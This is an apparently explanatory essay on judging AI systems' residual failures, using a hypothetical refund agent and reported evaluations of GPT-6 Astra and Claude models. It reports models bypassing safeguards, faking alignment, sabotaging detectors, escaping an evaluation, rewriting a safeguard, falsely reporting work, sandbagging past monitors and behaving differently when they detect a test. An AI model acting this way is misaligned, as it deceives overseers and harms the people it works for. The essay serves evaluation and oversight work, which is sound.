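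Both assumptions could easily fail. Someone who expects a fix can collect hundreds of answers in an afternoon and use them for months after the developer has fixed the jailbreak. In the example, about four attempts begin in a normal month. If the jailbreak attracts 20, and each person saves enough answers to have the full 1% chance of success, the expected harm from that month is $20 million, four times what the assistant was supposed to add in a year. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because later questions often depend on the results of earlier steps, and nobody can save answers to questions they haven't thought of. A developer could test this by giving red-teamers one day of unrestricted access and measuring how much of the whole task their saved answers cover.

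Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that taking a month to repair the safeguards is too slow when a few answers are enough to cause great harm. In those cases the developer can't rely on repairs.

### When partial help is tolerable

In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic classed the bypass as minor and trained a new filter to block it. The filter blocks the technique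 in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

Comparing the model with weaker ones was a sensible test, because an attacker gains little from help that is already available elsewhere. But the comparison covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and it would take separate evidence to show that the same bypass couldn't produce more dangerous help. Anthropic also had a reason to judge the bypass minor, because it had a product to restore. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers generally grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have an incentive to play them down. They welcome Anthropic's draft severity scale as a step towards a shared standard.

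Whether incomplete help is tolerable depends on which part is missing. An answer that gives nine steps out of ten may be harmless if the missing step takes years of training, but it is nearly as bad as a full answer if that step is in any textbook. FAR.AI's results don't settle how harmful the answers were, because its grader accepted answers with half of the listed harmful content and the team didn't check their accuracy.

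Attackers can also combine answers that are harmless separately. The refund agent might confirm in one conversation that an email address belongs to a customer, and in another mention the date of that customer's last order. A grader who read either conversation alone would probably pass it. But if the shop's phone staff accept the two facts together as proof of identity, a stranger could take over the account. An attacker could also collect the answers from several models, none of which gave dangerous help by itself.

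Under Anthropic's draft scale, graders can raise a jailbreak's level if it is worse when combined with other known jailbreaks. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 50 tolerated failures make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. It is easier to start from the harm and list what an attacker would need to cause it. The shop could list everything its phone staff accept as proof of identity, and stop the agent from revealing any of it until a customer has passed the identity check.

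## When a small failure is a sign of a larger one

Suppose a reviewer reading the refund agent's 24 wrong refunds finds one where the agent wrote in the order record that it had checked the delivery status, but its log contains no such check. The $20 lost matters less than the possibility that the agent has a general habit of claiming work it hasn't done. The warehouse confirmation that the agent invented in an earlier example raises the same concern.

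### How much one failure should change the estimate

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move an estimate. Say the shop starts with a 1% probability that the agent has a hidden systematic problem, in this case the habit of reporting work it hasn't done. An audit, meaning a full review of one test run, would find a minor false report 60% of the time if the agent had the problem. It would also find one 5% of the time if the agent didn't, because a crashed tool or a garbled log can produce a false entry too. After the audit finds one, the probability of a hidden problem is

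$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.01}{0.60 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.11.$$

The estimate rises elevenfold because the finding is 12 times as likely with the problem as without it. Other findings move it much less.

| Audit finding | Chance with the problem | Chance without it | Probability of the problem afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minor false report | 60% | 5% | 11% |
| An ordinary slip, such as a miscalculated refund | 60% | 50% | 1.2% |
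| No false report | 40% | 95% | 0.4% |

At 11%, the agent is still probably sound. But if the hidden problem would cost the shop $2 million a year, the expected annual loss has risen from $20,000 to about $216,000, which easily justifies a $10,000 investigation.

The result depends most on how often a sound agent produces the same failure. If that rate were 1% instead of 5%, the false report would raise the probability to 38%. Raising the 60% to 90% would only bring it to 15%. The shop would learn a lot by running the same audit on agents it has good reason to trust. The starting estimate also matters, since a reviewer who began at 5% would now be at 39%. A second false report would raise the shop's estimate from 11% to 59%, but only if it had a separate cause. Two false entries caused by one tool failure should count once.

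A sound agent to compare with can be hard to find. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested on hacking exercises sometimes tried to cheat, which it defined as taking an action that was forbidden or outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. A single attempt to cheat is therefore weak evidence that a model is worse than the others. The cheating isn't necessarily harmless, though, because all of the models may have the same underlying problem. If they do, the 1% starting estimate needs to change.

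### Whether narrow faults come with broad ones

The shop's 60% figure is invented, but there is some evidence about the real one from experiments in which researchers gave models a narrow fault and then looked for others.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a coding assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. On eight questions they had selected, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some in which it argued that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%.

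One of their control experiments is important for judging residual failures. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but this time the user in the training examples said the code was for a computer security class. That copy gave almost no misaligned answers. So the insecure code alone didn't produce the broad change, and the researchers suspect the original model had picked up on the apparent intent behind the code.

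Other teams have reproduced the effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and got misaligned answers to as many as 40% of unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks such as writing poems. After this training, GPT-4.1 produced fantasies of dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down, although the effect was weaker in smaller models.

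Anthropic's November 2025 study, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, examined reward hacking under conditions closer to ordinary training. In reward hacking, a model earns its training reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The team gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew were open to those tricks. When the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests for quite different misbehaviour. When asked to write code for a tool to detect reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the tool in 12% of runs. In half of its replies to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning showed that it was pretending to be aligned.

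As in the insecure code experiment, the effect on other behaviour depended on how the act was presented. When the team told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

Betley's and Anthropic's teams both trained the fault into their models, which limits what a reviewer can conclude from their work. They showed that teaching a model one bad habit can lead to others. They didn't measure how often ordinary models with a small fault also have a large one, which is the number the shop needs. Betley and colleagues also used thousands of examples of the same fault and found a weaker effect with 500, while the refund agent made one false entry in 3,000 trials. The experiments make it plausible that a false report and a worse problem could have a common source, but they don't justify an estimate much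 above the shop's 11%.

### What safety engineers learn from harmless events

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a method called accident sequence precursor analysis to estimate how likely harmless events were to have ended in damage to the reactor core. Analysts take a risk model of the plant, mark whatever failed as failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining protections would have failed too. An event counts as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor lid, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick. Nobody was hurt, but the commission's analysts put the chance of core damage at about six in 1,000.

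The same method can separate two events that cost the refund shop nothing. In one, the agent tries to pay out $900 by mistake, and the payment software, which misses one such error in 10,000, stops it. In the other, the agent enters a wrong bank account, and the customer catches the error because of a warning message that one customer in 20 ignores. A scale that records only outcomes would give both events the same low grade, although the second was 500 times more likely to cause a loss. The shop would struggle to do this for every failure because it lacks the detailed plant models and decades of data on pumps and valves that nuclear analysts have, but it can at least list what kept each failure from causing a loss.

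The industry had also missed a warning at Davis-Besse in 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. The core was unharmed because the reactor was running at only 9% power and someone noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, the same type of failure and the same misreading occurred at Three Mile Island with the reactor at nearly full power, and about half the core melted. The mild outcome at Davis-Besse had not shown that the fault was minor.

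NASA had a longer series of warnings before it lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and since the second flight, in 1981, engineers had been finding rings partly eaten away by hot gas. The shuttle came back safely each time, and NASA's managers came to treat the erosion as an acceptable risk. They argued that a ring burned through a third of its radius still had a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning because the designers had never intended the rings to erode. Any erosion meant that the engineers didn't understand the joint, so a safety factor calculated from the erosion was meaningless.

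The engineers also had data that could have revealed the cause. The commission found heat damage to the rings on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights. The launch took place in much colder weather. But the discussion the night before centred on flights with damage, and the pattern was hard to see among those alone. The shop could make the same mistake if it studied only the agent's failed trials. It may find that all the false entries came from trials with a slow delivery service, but it also has to check how many slow trials went well.

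In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the warnings before the launch looked weak and routine at the time, and that managers mostly followed their own rules as they gradually widened what they accepted. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Because a complex system produces far more anomalies than anyone can investigate fully, a workable rule is to investigate any failure that the designers thought couldn't happen, even if it did no harm. This rule covers the refund agent's false entry but not a miscalculated refund.

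Some people go further and claim that minor and major accidents occur in a fixed ratio. Herbert Heinrich, who worked in insurance in the US, wrote in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many companies took this to mean that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion. Later researchers found other ratios in other industries, and critics have pointed out that Heinrich's original data no longer exist. The strongest counterexamples come from places where minor and major accidents have different causes. In 2005 an overfilled tower of fuel led to an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City that killed 15 people. Handrails and safety boots, which prevent falls and cuts, do nothing to prevent overfilling. US investigators concluded that the site's low rate of personal injuries had misled the company about the danger.

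A weaker version of the claim, that minor and major accidents often have the same causes whatever their ratio, has better support. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) tested it on British railway incidents. Of 21 types of cause, only three appeared at significantly different rates in near misses, cases of damage and injuries. If the refund agent's minor errors all come from an old help page, halving them won't make wrongly changed bank accounts any rarer. But if they come from confusing two customers, the same confusion could also lead the agent to change the wrong customer's bank account.

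### Testing the claim that failures stay in low-stakes settings

Apollo Research's data-label test provides some support for the claim that GPT-6 Astra's failures stay in low-stakes settings. There were 17 falsifications in the original 10,000 runs. OpenAI reports that the model falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would do. At the original rate, it would have produced about 34 falsifications in those runs, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

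Even so, a clean result here could mean that the model falsifies less when more is at stake, or that it falsifies less when someone has just told it why accuracy matters. The second would not be very reassuring, because few users explain the consequences of an error before asking for help. To tell the two apart, testers would have to raise the stakes without announcing them, for example by letting the model find out from a file that doctors will use the data.

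On September 28, 2026, AISI published a test with much higher apparent stakes. AISI gave models difficult hacking exercises in a simulation and recorded whether they carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the figures describe the model without its main protection. Astra may have scored higher partly because it is a more capable hacker and finishes attacks that the others abandon. But AISI also found more unsanctioned attack activity in general, so skill can't be the whole explanation.

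AISI's main caveat was again that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which would make the 29.2% a poor guide to real use. But a model can also mistake real surroundings for simulated ones. According to OpenAI's account of AISI's earlier tests, models from other developers had wrongly declared parts of their surroundings to be simulated before going out of bounds in real incidents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, some agents it was testing with open internet access and some safety filters disabled took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI concluded only that Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

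The tests at least undermine any general claim that Astra oversteps only in small matters. They also suggest why it oversteps. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. OpenAI says that misbehaviour in coding work mostly comes from eagerness to finish the task and from assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. The results of AISI's pre-release tests fit that description well, since attacks were far rarer when the instructions ruled out the internet than when they didn't mention it. A model that treats silence as permission could interpret a refund policy, or an order to tidy up a database, in the same way.

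### Whether Astra's improvement was broad

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an internal hacking evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and called it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Critics replied that the largest improvements were on tests resembling the Hugging Face incident, which would be expected if OpenAI had suppressed known symptoms without fixing their cause.

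| Test | Resemblance to the incident | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a planted shortcut in a hacking exercise | Close | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board for agents | Close | 52% | 0% | 100% |
| Tries to get past a reviewer that blocked a command | Partial | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| Looks for a way round a barrier such as "access denied" | Partial | 64% | 19% | 70% |
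| Causes unintended outcomes in workplace software | Slight | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |

Failures disappeared on the tests most like the incident and became less common on the others. Severe flags in replayed coding tasks fell by only about half. This pattern is real, although the judgements of how closely each test resembles the incident are rough.

OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, from the choice of pretraining data to how the model's work was graded during reinforcement learning. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its safety document to explain how the tests related to the training. It had built the tests involving the reviewer and the barriers only after Astra's training was complete. It developed the planted-shortcut test in response to the incident, but says it never built training exercises to match that test. It did penalise cheating and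 unauthorised actions whenever they came up in other tasks, and it regards the clean result as a sign that the effect of those penalties carried over to the test. It describes the results together as "some evidence of generalization".

Part of the pattern may also come from how the tests were designed. Test designers who have just watched one model fail will write tests on which that model does badly. OpenAI repeatedly revised the message-board test to draw out bad behaviour, and almost any new model would probably have looked good next to GPT-5.6 Sol on such a test. The critics' explanation doesn't account for the large gains in workplace software, where a model trained only to avoid a repeat of July should have improved very little.

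AISI's supply-chain test is the most awkward result for OpenAI, because Astra did worse than Sol on it. Astra never attacked the planted shortcut, which Sol attacked more than half the time, but it completed unrequested supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as Sol. AISI based this test on real incidents too, so resemblance to a past incident doesn't guarantee a good score. Astra seems to behave better than Sol in most of the situations OpenAI measured, but nobody seems to have shown yet that the cause of Sol's behaviour is gone.

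Training can fix a failure that a test found without removing its cause, because it rewards what the model does in the training situations. If a model cheats because it tends to finish tasks by any means, penalising cheating on hacking exercises may weaken that tendency or may only teach the model not to cheat on hacking exercises. Both outcomes look the same on a test made of hacking exercises. In Anthropic's reward-hacking study, a misaligned model given ordinary safety training based on chats behaved well in chat-like tests but kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. Betley and colleagues produced a more extreme case by training a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions almost only when they contained that phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

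The models that followed Astra suggest that dishonest reporting, at least, has persisted despite attempts to fix it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI would look for the root cause of that model's problems and reward correct behaviour in further training. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its safety document, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Leaving out an obstacle is a small failure, much like the refund agent's false entry, but the return of dishonest reporting in a later model is a reason to ask whether anyone has found the cause.

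### When the model recognises the test

A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test produces the same clean result as a model that always behaves well. OpenAI and Apollo Research found evidence that this affects real scores when they trained o3 to withhold less information. Making models more aware that they were being evaluated reduced their covert misbehaviour, and making them less aware increased it. OpenAI says evaluators can treat a test in which the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored much like a test whose questions the model saw in training.

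Evaluators can discard the runs in which the model recognised the test, but this correction fails if those are exactly the runs that matter. If the refund agent recognised the test in 40% of its 3,000 trials, 1,800 informative trials would remain, and the upper bound on a failure that never occurred would rise only from 0.1% to 0.17%. Suppose instead that only 30 trials involve a change of bank details, and the testers gave all 30 customers the same obviously fake account number. The agent might recognise just those 30, or 1% of the total, and the test would then provide no evidence about how it handles changes of bank details. Evaluators should therefore report how often the model recognised the test among the runs in which it had a chance to fail.

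Nobody can fully measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. Testers usually count the remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning, and Astra made such remarks in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at its highest reasoning setting. But OpenAI found that Astra controls the content of its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, so it may recognise tests without mentioning them there. A similar doubt applies to Anthropic's models. After testing whether they would undermine safety research, AISI wrote that it could not rule out that awareness of the evaluation had changed their behaviour. More realistic tests are the best available remedy, and replaying past conversations is one way to build them.

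### Investigating a small failure

The refund shop can't investigate all 24 wrong refunds in depth. It should start with any failure that a sound agent would rarely produce or that came close to a serious loss, and work through it in this order:

1. Reproduce it. The team runs the same conversation 200 times with the same version and settings. If the false entry appears in 30 runs, the team has a fault that it can study. If it never reappears, the upper bound for that conversation is 1.5%, but the original failure still happened and stays on the record.

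2. Vary the stakes. The team changes the price of the goods from $20 to $900 and leaves everything else alone, including the tone of the request. If 12 of 300 cheap orders have false entries and none of 300 expensive ones do, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Even then, the true rate on expensive orders could be as high as 1%, so the result alone wouldn't justify letting the agent handle them.

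3. Look for intent or concealment. There is no need to settle what an AI system can intend, because the team can test whether the failure depends on the chance of getting caught. In half of the runs, the instructions say that a supervisor reads every record, and in the other half that nobody does. If false entries are much rarer under supervision, the original test probably made the agent look better than it is. The team should also ask the agent afterwards whether it made the check. AISI found that models often didn't admit to cheating when questioned, so a denial is worth recording and a reassuring answer is worth little.

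4. Find the cause. The agent's instructions might require a delivery status in every record, which leaves it no honest option when the delivery service doesn't respond. The team can test this by allowing the entry "unknown". If the false entries stop, and start again when the team restores the old instruction, it has good evidence of a cause. A filter that rejects unsupported entries would also clean up the records, but the agent might then tell customers the same falsehood in the chat.

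5. Retest on unseen cases. People who don't know about the repair should write the new cases, and these should cover other places where the same cause could operate, such as claims to have emailed a customer or confirmed an identity. AISI found past incidents valuable for designing tests, but Help Net Security quotes its warning that spotting failures no earlier model has shown is still "an urgent and open technical question".

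If the team never finds a cause, the shop can still lower its estimate with more evidence. With the figures above, three clean audits on new cases would bring the probability of a hidden problem from 11% back to just under 1%, provided the agent doesn't recognise them as tests.

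## Giving the verdict: pass, conditional pass or fail

Suppose the refund shop traces the agent's false entry to an instruction that required a delivery status in every order record. The shop now lets the agent write "unknown", and testers who didn't know about the repair have found no false entries in new cases. The results still don't support a simple yes or no on whether the agent can start work, because it met its limit for wrong refunds, but the tests for disclosures and wrongly changed bank details were too short to be conclusive.

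### Four possible verdicts

| Verdict | What the evidence shows | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The system meets every acceptance criterion for its task | The organisation uses it for that task and keeps checking it |
| Conditional pass | The system is acceptable only with stated restrictions, monitoring or further tests | The organisation uses it within those conditions |
| Not shown | The evidence is too weak to tell whether the system meets the criteria | The developer runs more or better tests, or narrows the task |
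| Fail | The system breaches a criterion | The developer changes the system or abandons it |

People often confuse "not shown" with "fail" because both keep a system out of unrestricted use. The refund agent revealed another customer's data once in 3,000 trials. With a 5% chance of error allowed at each end, its true rate could be anywhere from one in 58,500 to one in 633. The shop's limit of one in 2,000 is well inside that range, so the test doesn't show whether the agent is safe enough.

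A longer test can separate the two. If the shop ran 9,500 trials, the number of disclosures would lead to these verdicts:

| Disclosures in 9,500 trials | Verdict on serious failures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Pass | An agent at the limit would do this well in under 5% of tests |
| 2 to 9 | Not shown | The true rate could be on either side of the limit |
| 10 or more | Fail | An agent at the limit would do this badly in under 5% of tests |

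An agent with three disclosures might still pass with a better-designed test or a stricter identity check, but after 15, more trials of the same version would waste money. For a hard block, one breach is enough for a fail, so nobody needs to estimate a rate.

Evidence can also be too weak for reasons other than the number of trials. Apollo Research ran 10,000 trials of GPT-6 Astra on its data-label task and still declined to draw a conclusion about the model's alignment, partly because the model so often recognised it was being tested. That result amounts to "not shown", and another 10,000 trials of the same kind wouldn't change it.

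A developer who says there is no evidence that a system is dangerous may be presenting "not shown" as a pass. A safety case doesn't allow this, because it requires the developer to show that the system is safe. It is less obvious who bears the burden of proof when a system is already in use. If thousands of customers depend on the refund agent and one weak test raises a doubt, restricting the agent while testers investigate may do less harm than switching it off.

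### What to write down

Someone reading the verdict a year later has to be able to tell what it covered. The record therefore needs six things:

- **The version.** This includes the instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* notes that its hacking results for GPT-6 Astra came from a version with Daybreak Blue access, a programme for vetted security workers, and not from the version that most customers get.
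- **The task.** The record states who will use the system, for what, and how often.
- **The acceptance criteria.** Each one needs the date on which the organisation fixed it.
- **The residual failures.** The list gives the number and class of each kind, along with any failures that the developer has since repaired.
- **The person who accepted them.** It should be a named person with the authority to refuse.
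- **What would reopen the decision.** This covers changes to the system, changes to its task, and new evidence.

A new use of the same model can reopen the decision. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and work continuously with little prompting. It ran separate tests for them, including one that gave an agent a series of related tasks with different permissions. The agent moderately exceeded its permissions in 8.6% of runs when five tasks came between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when ten did. None of the breaches was severe. Tests on single tasks could not have revealed this pattern.

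People OpenAI asked to attack the dots also found weaknesses, and the company launched the dots with some of these unfixed. It explained that the attacks were often hard to reproduce and typically needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques. Giving a reason like this makes it possible to check later whether the residual failure is still acceptable. If someone published a simple, reliable attack, the reason would no longer hold and OpenAI would have to reconsider.

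### The refund agent's verdict

The shop can deal with the critical class without another trial by giving the agent a login that can't change bank details and sending those requests, about 27 a day, to its staff. If each takes ten minutes, that is four and a half hours of work a day, which costs far less than a possible loss of $50 million a year. Engineers can confirm that the restriction works by trying to change an account with the agent's login.

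The agent could still cause a wrong change indirectly. If it passed a request to a clerk with a note falsely saying it had confirmed the customer's identity, the clerk might change the wrong account. The agent has already written one false record, so staff have to check identity themselves and ignore anything the agent says about it.

The agent passes on the serious class only if it makes at most one disclosure in 9,500 new trials. The first 3,000 trials don't count, because the shop ran them without a plan for this class and has since changed the agent. Strengthening the identity check before starting would be sensible. At the rate seen so far, one disclosure in 3,000 trials, the agent would have only an 18% chance of passing. If the better check cut the rate to one in 20,000, the chance would be 92%.

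Until the plan is complete, the agent may work only with human approval. If it handles 1,000 conversations a day and checking each one takes a minute, reading every reply before it goes out would keep two clerks busy. The shop also has to test the clerks by planting disclosures among the drafts. If they catch 19 out of 20, a disclosure would reach a customer about once in 60 days at the observed rate, or once in 13 days at the upper bound. The shop should keep running these tests in case the clerks become less careful.

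The supervised conversations can serve as the 9,500 trials, which would take about ten days. The shop has to decide to use them this way before it begins, keep the version fixed, and count every disclosure in a draft as a failure, even if a clerk stopped it. It needs a second reader for drafts that contain personal data, since a disclosure that the clerk missed would otherwise count as a success.

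For now, then, the agent gets a conditional pass, and the shop writes this record:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Fixed model version and settings, corrected instructions, login without access to bank details |
| Task | Questions in English about one order, and small refunds, in up to 1,000 conversations a day |
| Criteria | Wrong refunds in at most 1% of trials; at most one disclosure in 9,500 trials; at least 90% of valid refunds and order queries completed |
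| Residual failures | 24 wrong refunds, one of them with a false entry whose cause the team has repaired; one disclosure |
| Accepted by | The shop's owner |
| Conditions | A clerk approves every reply until the 9,500 trials are complete |
| Reopened by | A second disclosure in the trials, any false record, or a new model, permission, language or kind of request |

If the agent completes the plan, the clerks can stop approving replies and the shop can increase the number of conversations. The owner should know, though, that one disclosure in 9,500 trials is compatible with a true rate just below one in 2,000. At that rate, a million conversations a year would expose almost 500 customers' data, at a cost of about $2.5 million. If that is more than she can accept, she needs a stricter limit and a longer test. If a second disclosure occurs before the trials are complete, the agent stays under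 human approval while the team looks for the cause. The next version then starts a new plan with both failures on its record.

### GPT-6 Astra's flags

OpenAI published many of the same details when it released GPT-6 Astra. The system card's closest equivalent to the shop's trials is the replay of OpenAI employees' coding tasks. Level 3 on the monitor's scale from 0 to 4 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one example, a user asked for emergency changes from an unreviewed copy of the code, but a safeguard allowed software to go live only from the reviewed copy, so Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception. In another, Astra gave an automated helper far more permissions than the job needed and turned off the approval step.

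Level 4 means the monitor classified the behaviour as part of a broader misaligned plan. The top two levels therefore measure different things. An agent that carelessly deleted a company's entire archive would belong at level 3, while one that took a small step in a hidden plan would belong at level 4. The absence of level 4 flags is evidence about the model's aims, but some of the failures could still have been very harmful.

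Astra received 34 level 3 flags in 54,218 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks, and neither received a level 4 flag. If the tasks were independent, the two-sided 95% interval for Astra's level 3 rate is about 430 to 880 flags per million tasks, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on its level 4 rate is about 55 per million. Nothing suggests that the level 4 rate is near that bound, because the monitor has only ever given a 4 by mistake or in artificial tests.

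Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the models. If we treat the two counts as independent, the data are compatible with a reduction of 30% to 70%.

The monitor is a greater source of doubt. It judged each task by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe misbehaviour, it would have to have caught only 42% of Astra's for the two models to be equally bad. A gap that large seems unlikely for acts such as deleting data, which a monitor can usually recognise without the reasoning, but it is more plausible for subtle deception.

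Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed it, the reduction was 57% instead of 53%, so this expressed awareness doesn't account for the improvement. Flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common, even though the total number of flags fell.

OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, because outside customers give the model different work. Critics have gone further. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points to the smaller gains in realistic settings. *GPT-6 Astra*, another LessWrong essay, objects to drawing any broad conclusion about alignment from the number of flags on mundane tasks. Astra seems to cause fewer visible problems in ordinary coding work than Sol did,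 but the flags can't show how it would behave if it had an unusual opportunity to do harm.

### The conditions on Astra's release

Astra's release was in effect a conditional pass. OpenAI released the model widely but restricted most people's use of its hacking abilities. It planned to widen access in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features. OpenAI also made the model refuse more requests from accounts that looked risky, and extended a monitoring system like its internal one to customers. The system reads the model's reasoning and actions during tool use, and can pause or end a conversation if it detects a severe problem.

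OpenAI acknowledges that the monitoring has gaps. It runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some customers who connect through their own software, it can send an alert but can't pause the work. It also detects some kinds of misbehaviour better than others. When testers told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, a specialised monitor with access to everything the model did caught the sabotage nearly every time, though Astra sometimes avoided triggering the urgent alert that summons OpenAI's security team. When testers told Astra to do badly on a coding test without being noticed, the first layer of the regular monitoring caught only 2.1% of cases. The monitoring is therefore evidence that someone would notice obvious sabotage, but not that someone would notice the model deliberately underperforming.

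Another condition is an instruction that tells the model when to ask the user for approval, for example before a purchase. In deliberately tricky workplace tests, this instruction reduced Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%. The rate of data leaks hardly changed (4.3% without the instruction and 4.5% with it), so these tests give no reason to rely on it to prevent leaks.

OpenAI knew that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, but released it because it was better at respecting restrictions. Better behaviour can reasonably make up for weaker oversight, but part of the evidence for Astra's better behaviour comes from a monitor that reads its reasoning, which has become less informative. OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card doesn't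 specify the limit, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a later model had crossed it.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than GPT-6 Astra, wrote better and handled complex jobs on its own. But it did worse at reporting honestly and at asking permission, even when using outside tools could be risky.

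OpenAI's Saachi Jain said the company has an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment before it releases a model, according to CBS News. Neither that report nor the September coverage by Engadget, Digital Trends and Business Standard gives a number for the bar, so an outsider can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of it, or whether OpenAI set it before the tests.

OpenAI does not withhold every model that is worse than the last on an important measure. It released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which behaved worse than its predecessor. The company seems to have let GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour compensate for weaker monitoring, but not to have let GPT-6.1 Astra's greater persistence compensate for worse behaviour.

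Strictness about honest reporting is justified because most of the conditions in a conditional pass depend on supervision. In Astra's system card, OpenAI wrote that a model that misrepresents its work interferes with people's ability to supervise it. A user who reads that a task went as planned has no reason to look further. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that OpenAI had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help. People depend more on a model's reports when they check its work less often.

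On the published evidence, the verdict looks like a fail rather than "not shown", because the tests found the misbehaviour. The verdict applies to one version only. Engadget reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for later GPT-6 models, and each of those will need its own verdict. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Without a published limit on dishonesty, nobody outside the company can say why that level was acceptable when the earlier one was not.

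### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic gives part of its verdict as a rating in words. In an October 2025 pilot report, it assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It rated this sabotage risk as "very low, but not completely negligible". It later rated the risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic released all three models.

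In the pilot report, Anthropic was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. It considered these two points insufficient, so it also examined specific ways the model might do harm and what would hinder each one. If the model's goals were worse than the tests suggested, its limited abilities and the company's controls would still offer some protection. That protection weakens as models improve, because a more capable model is more likely to succeed if it attempts sabotage.

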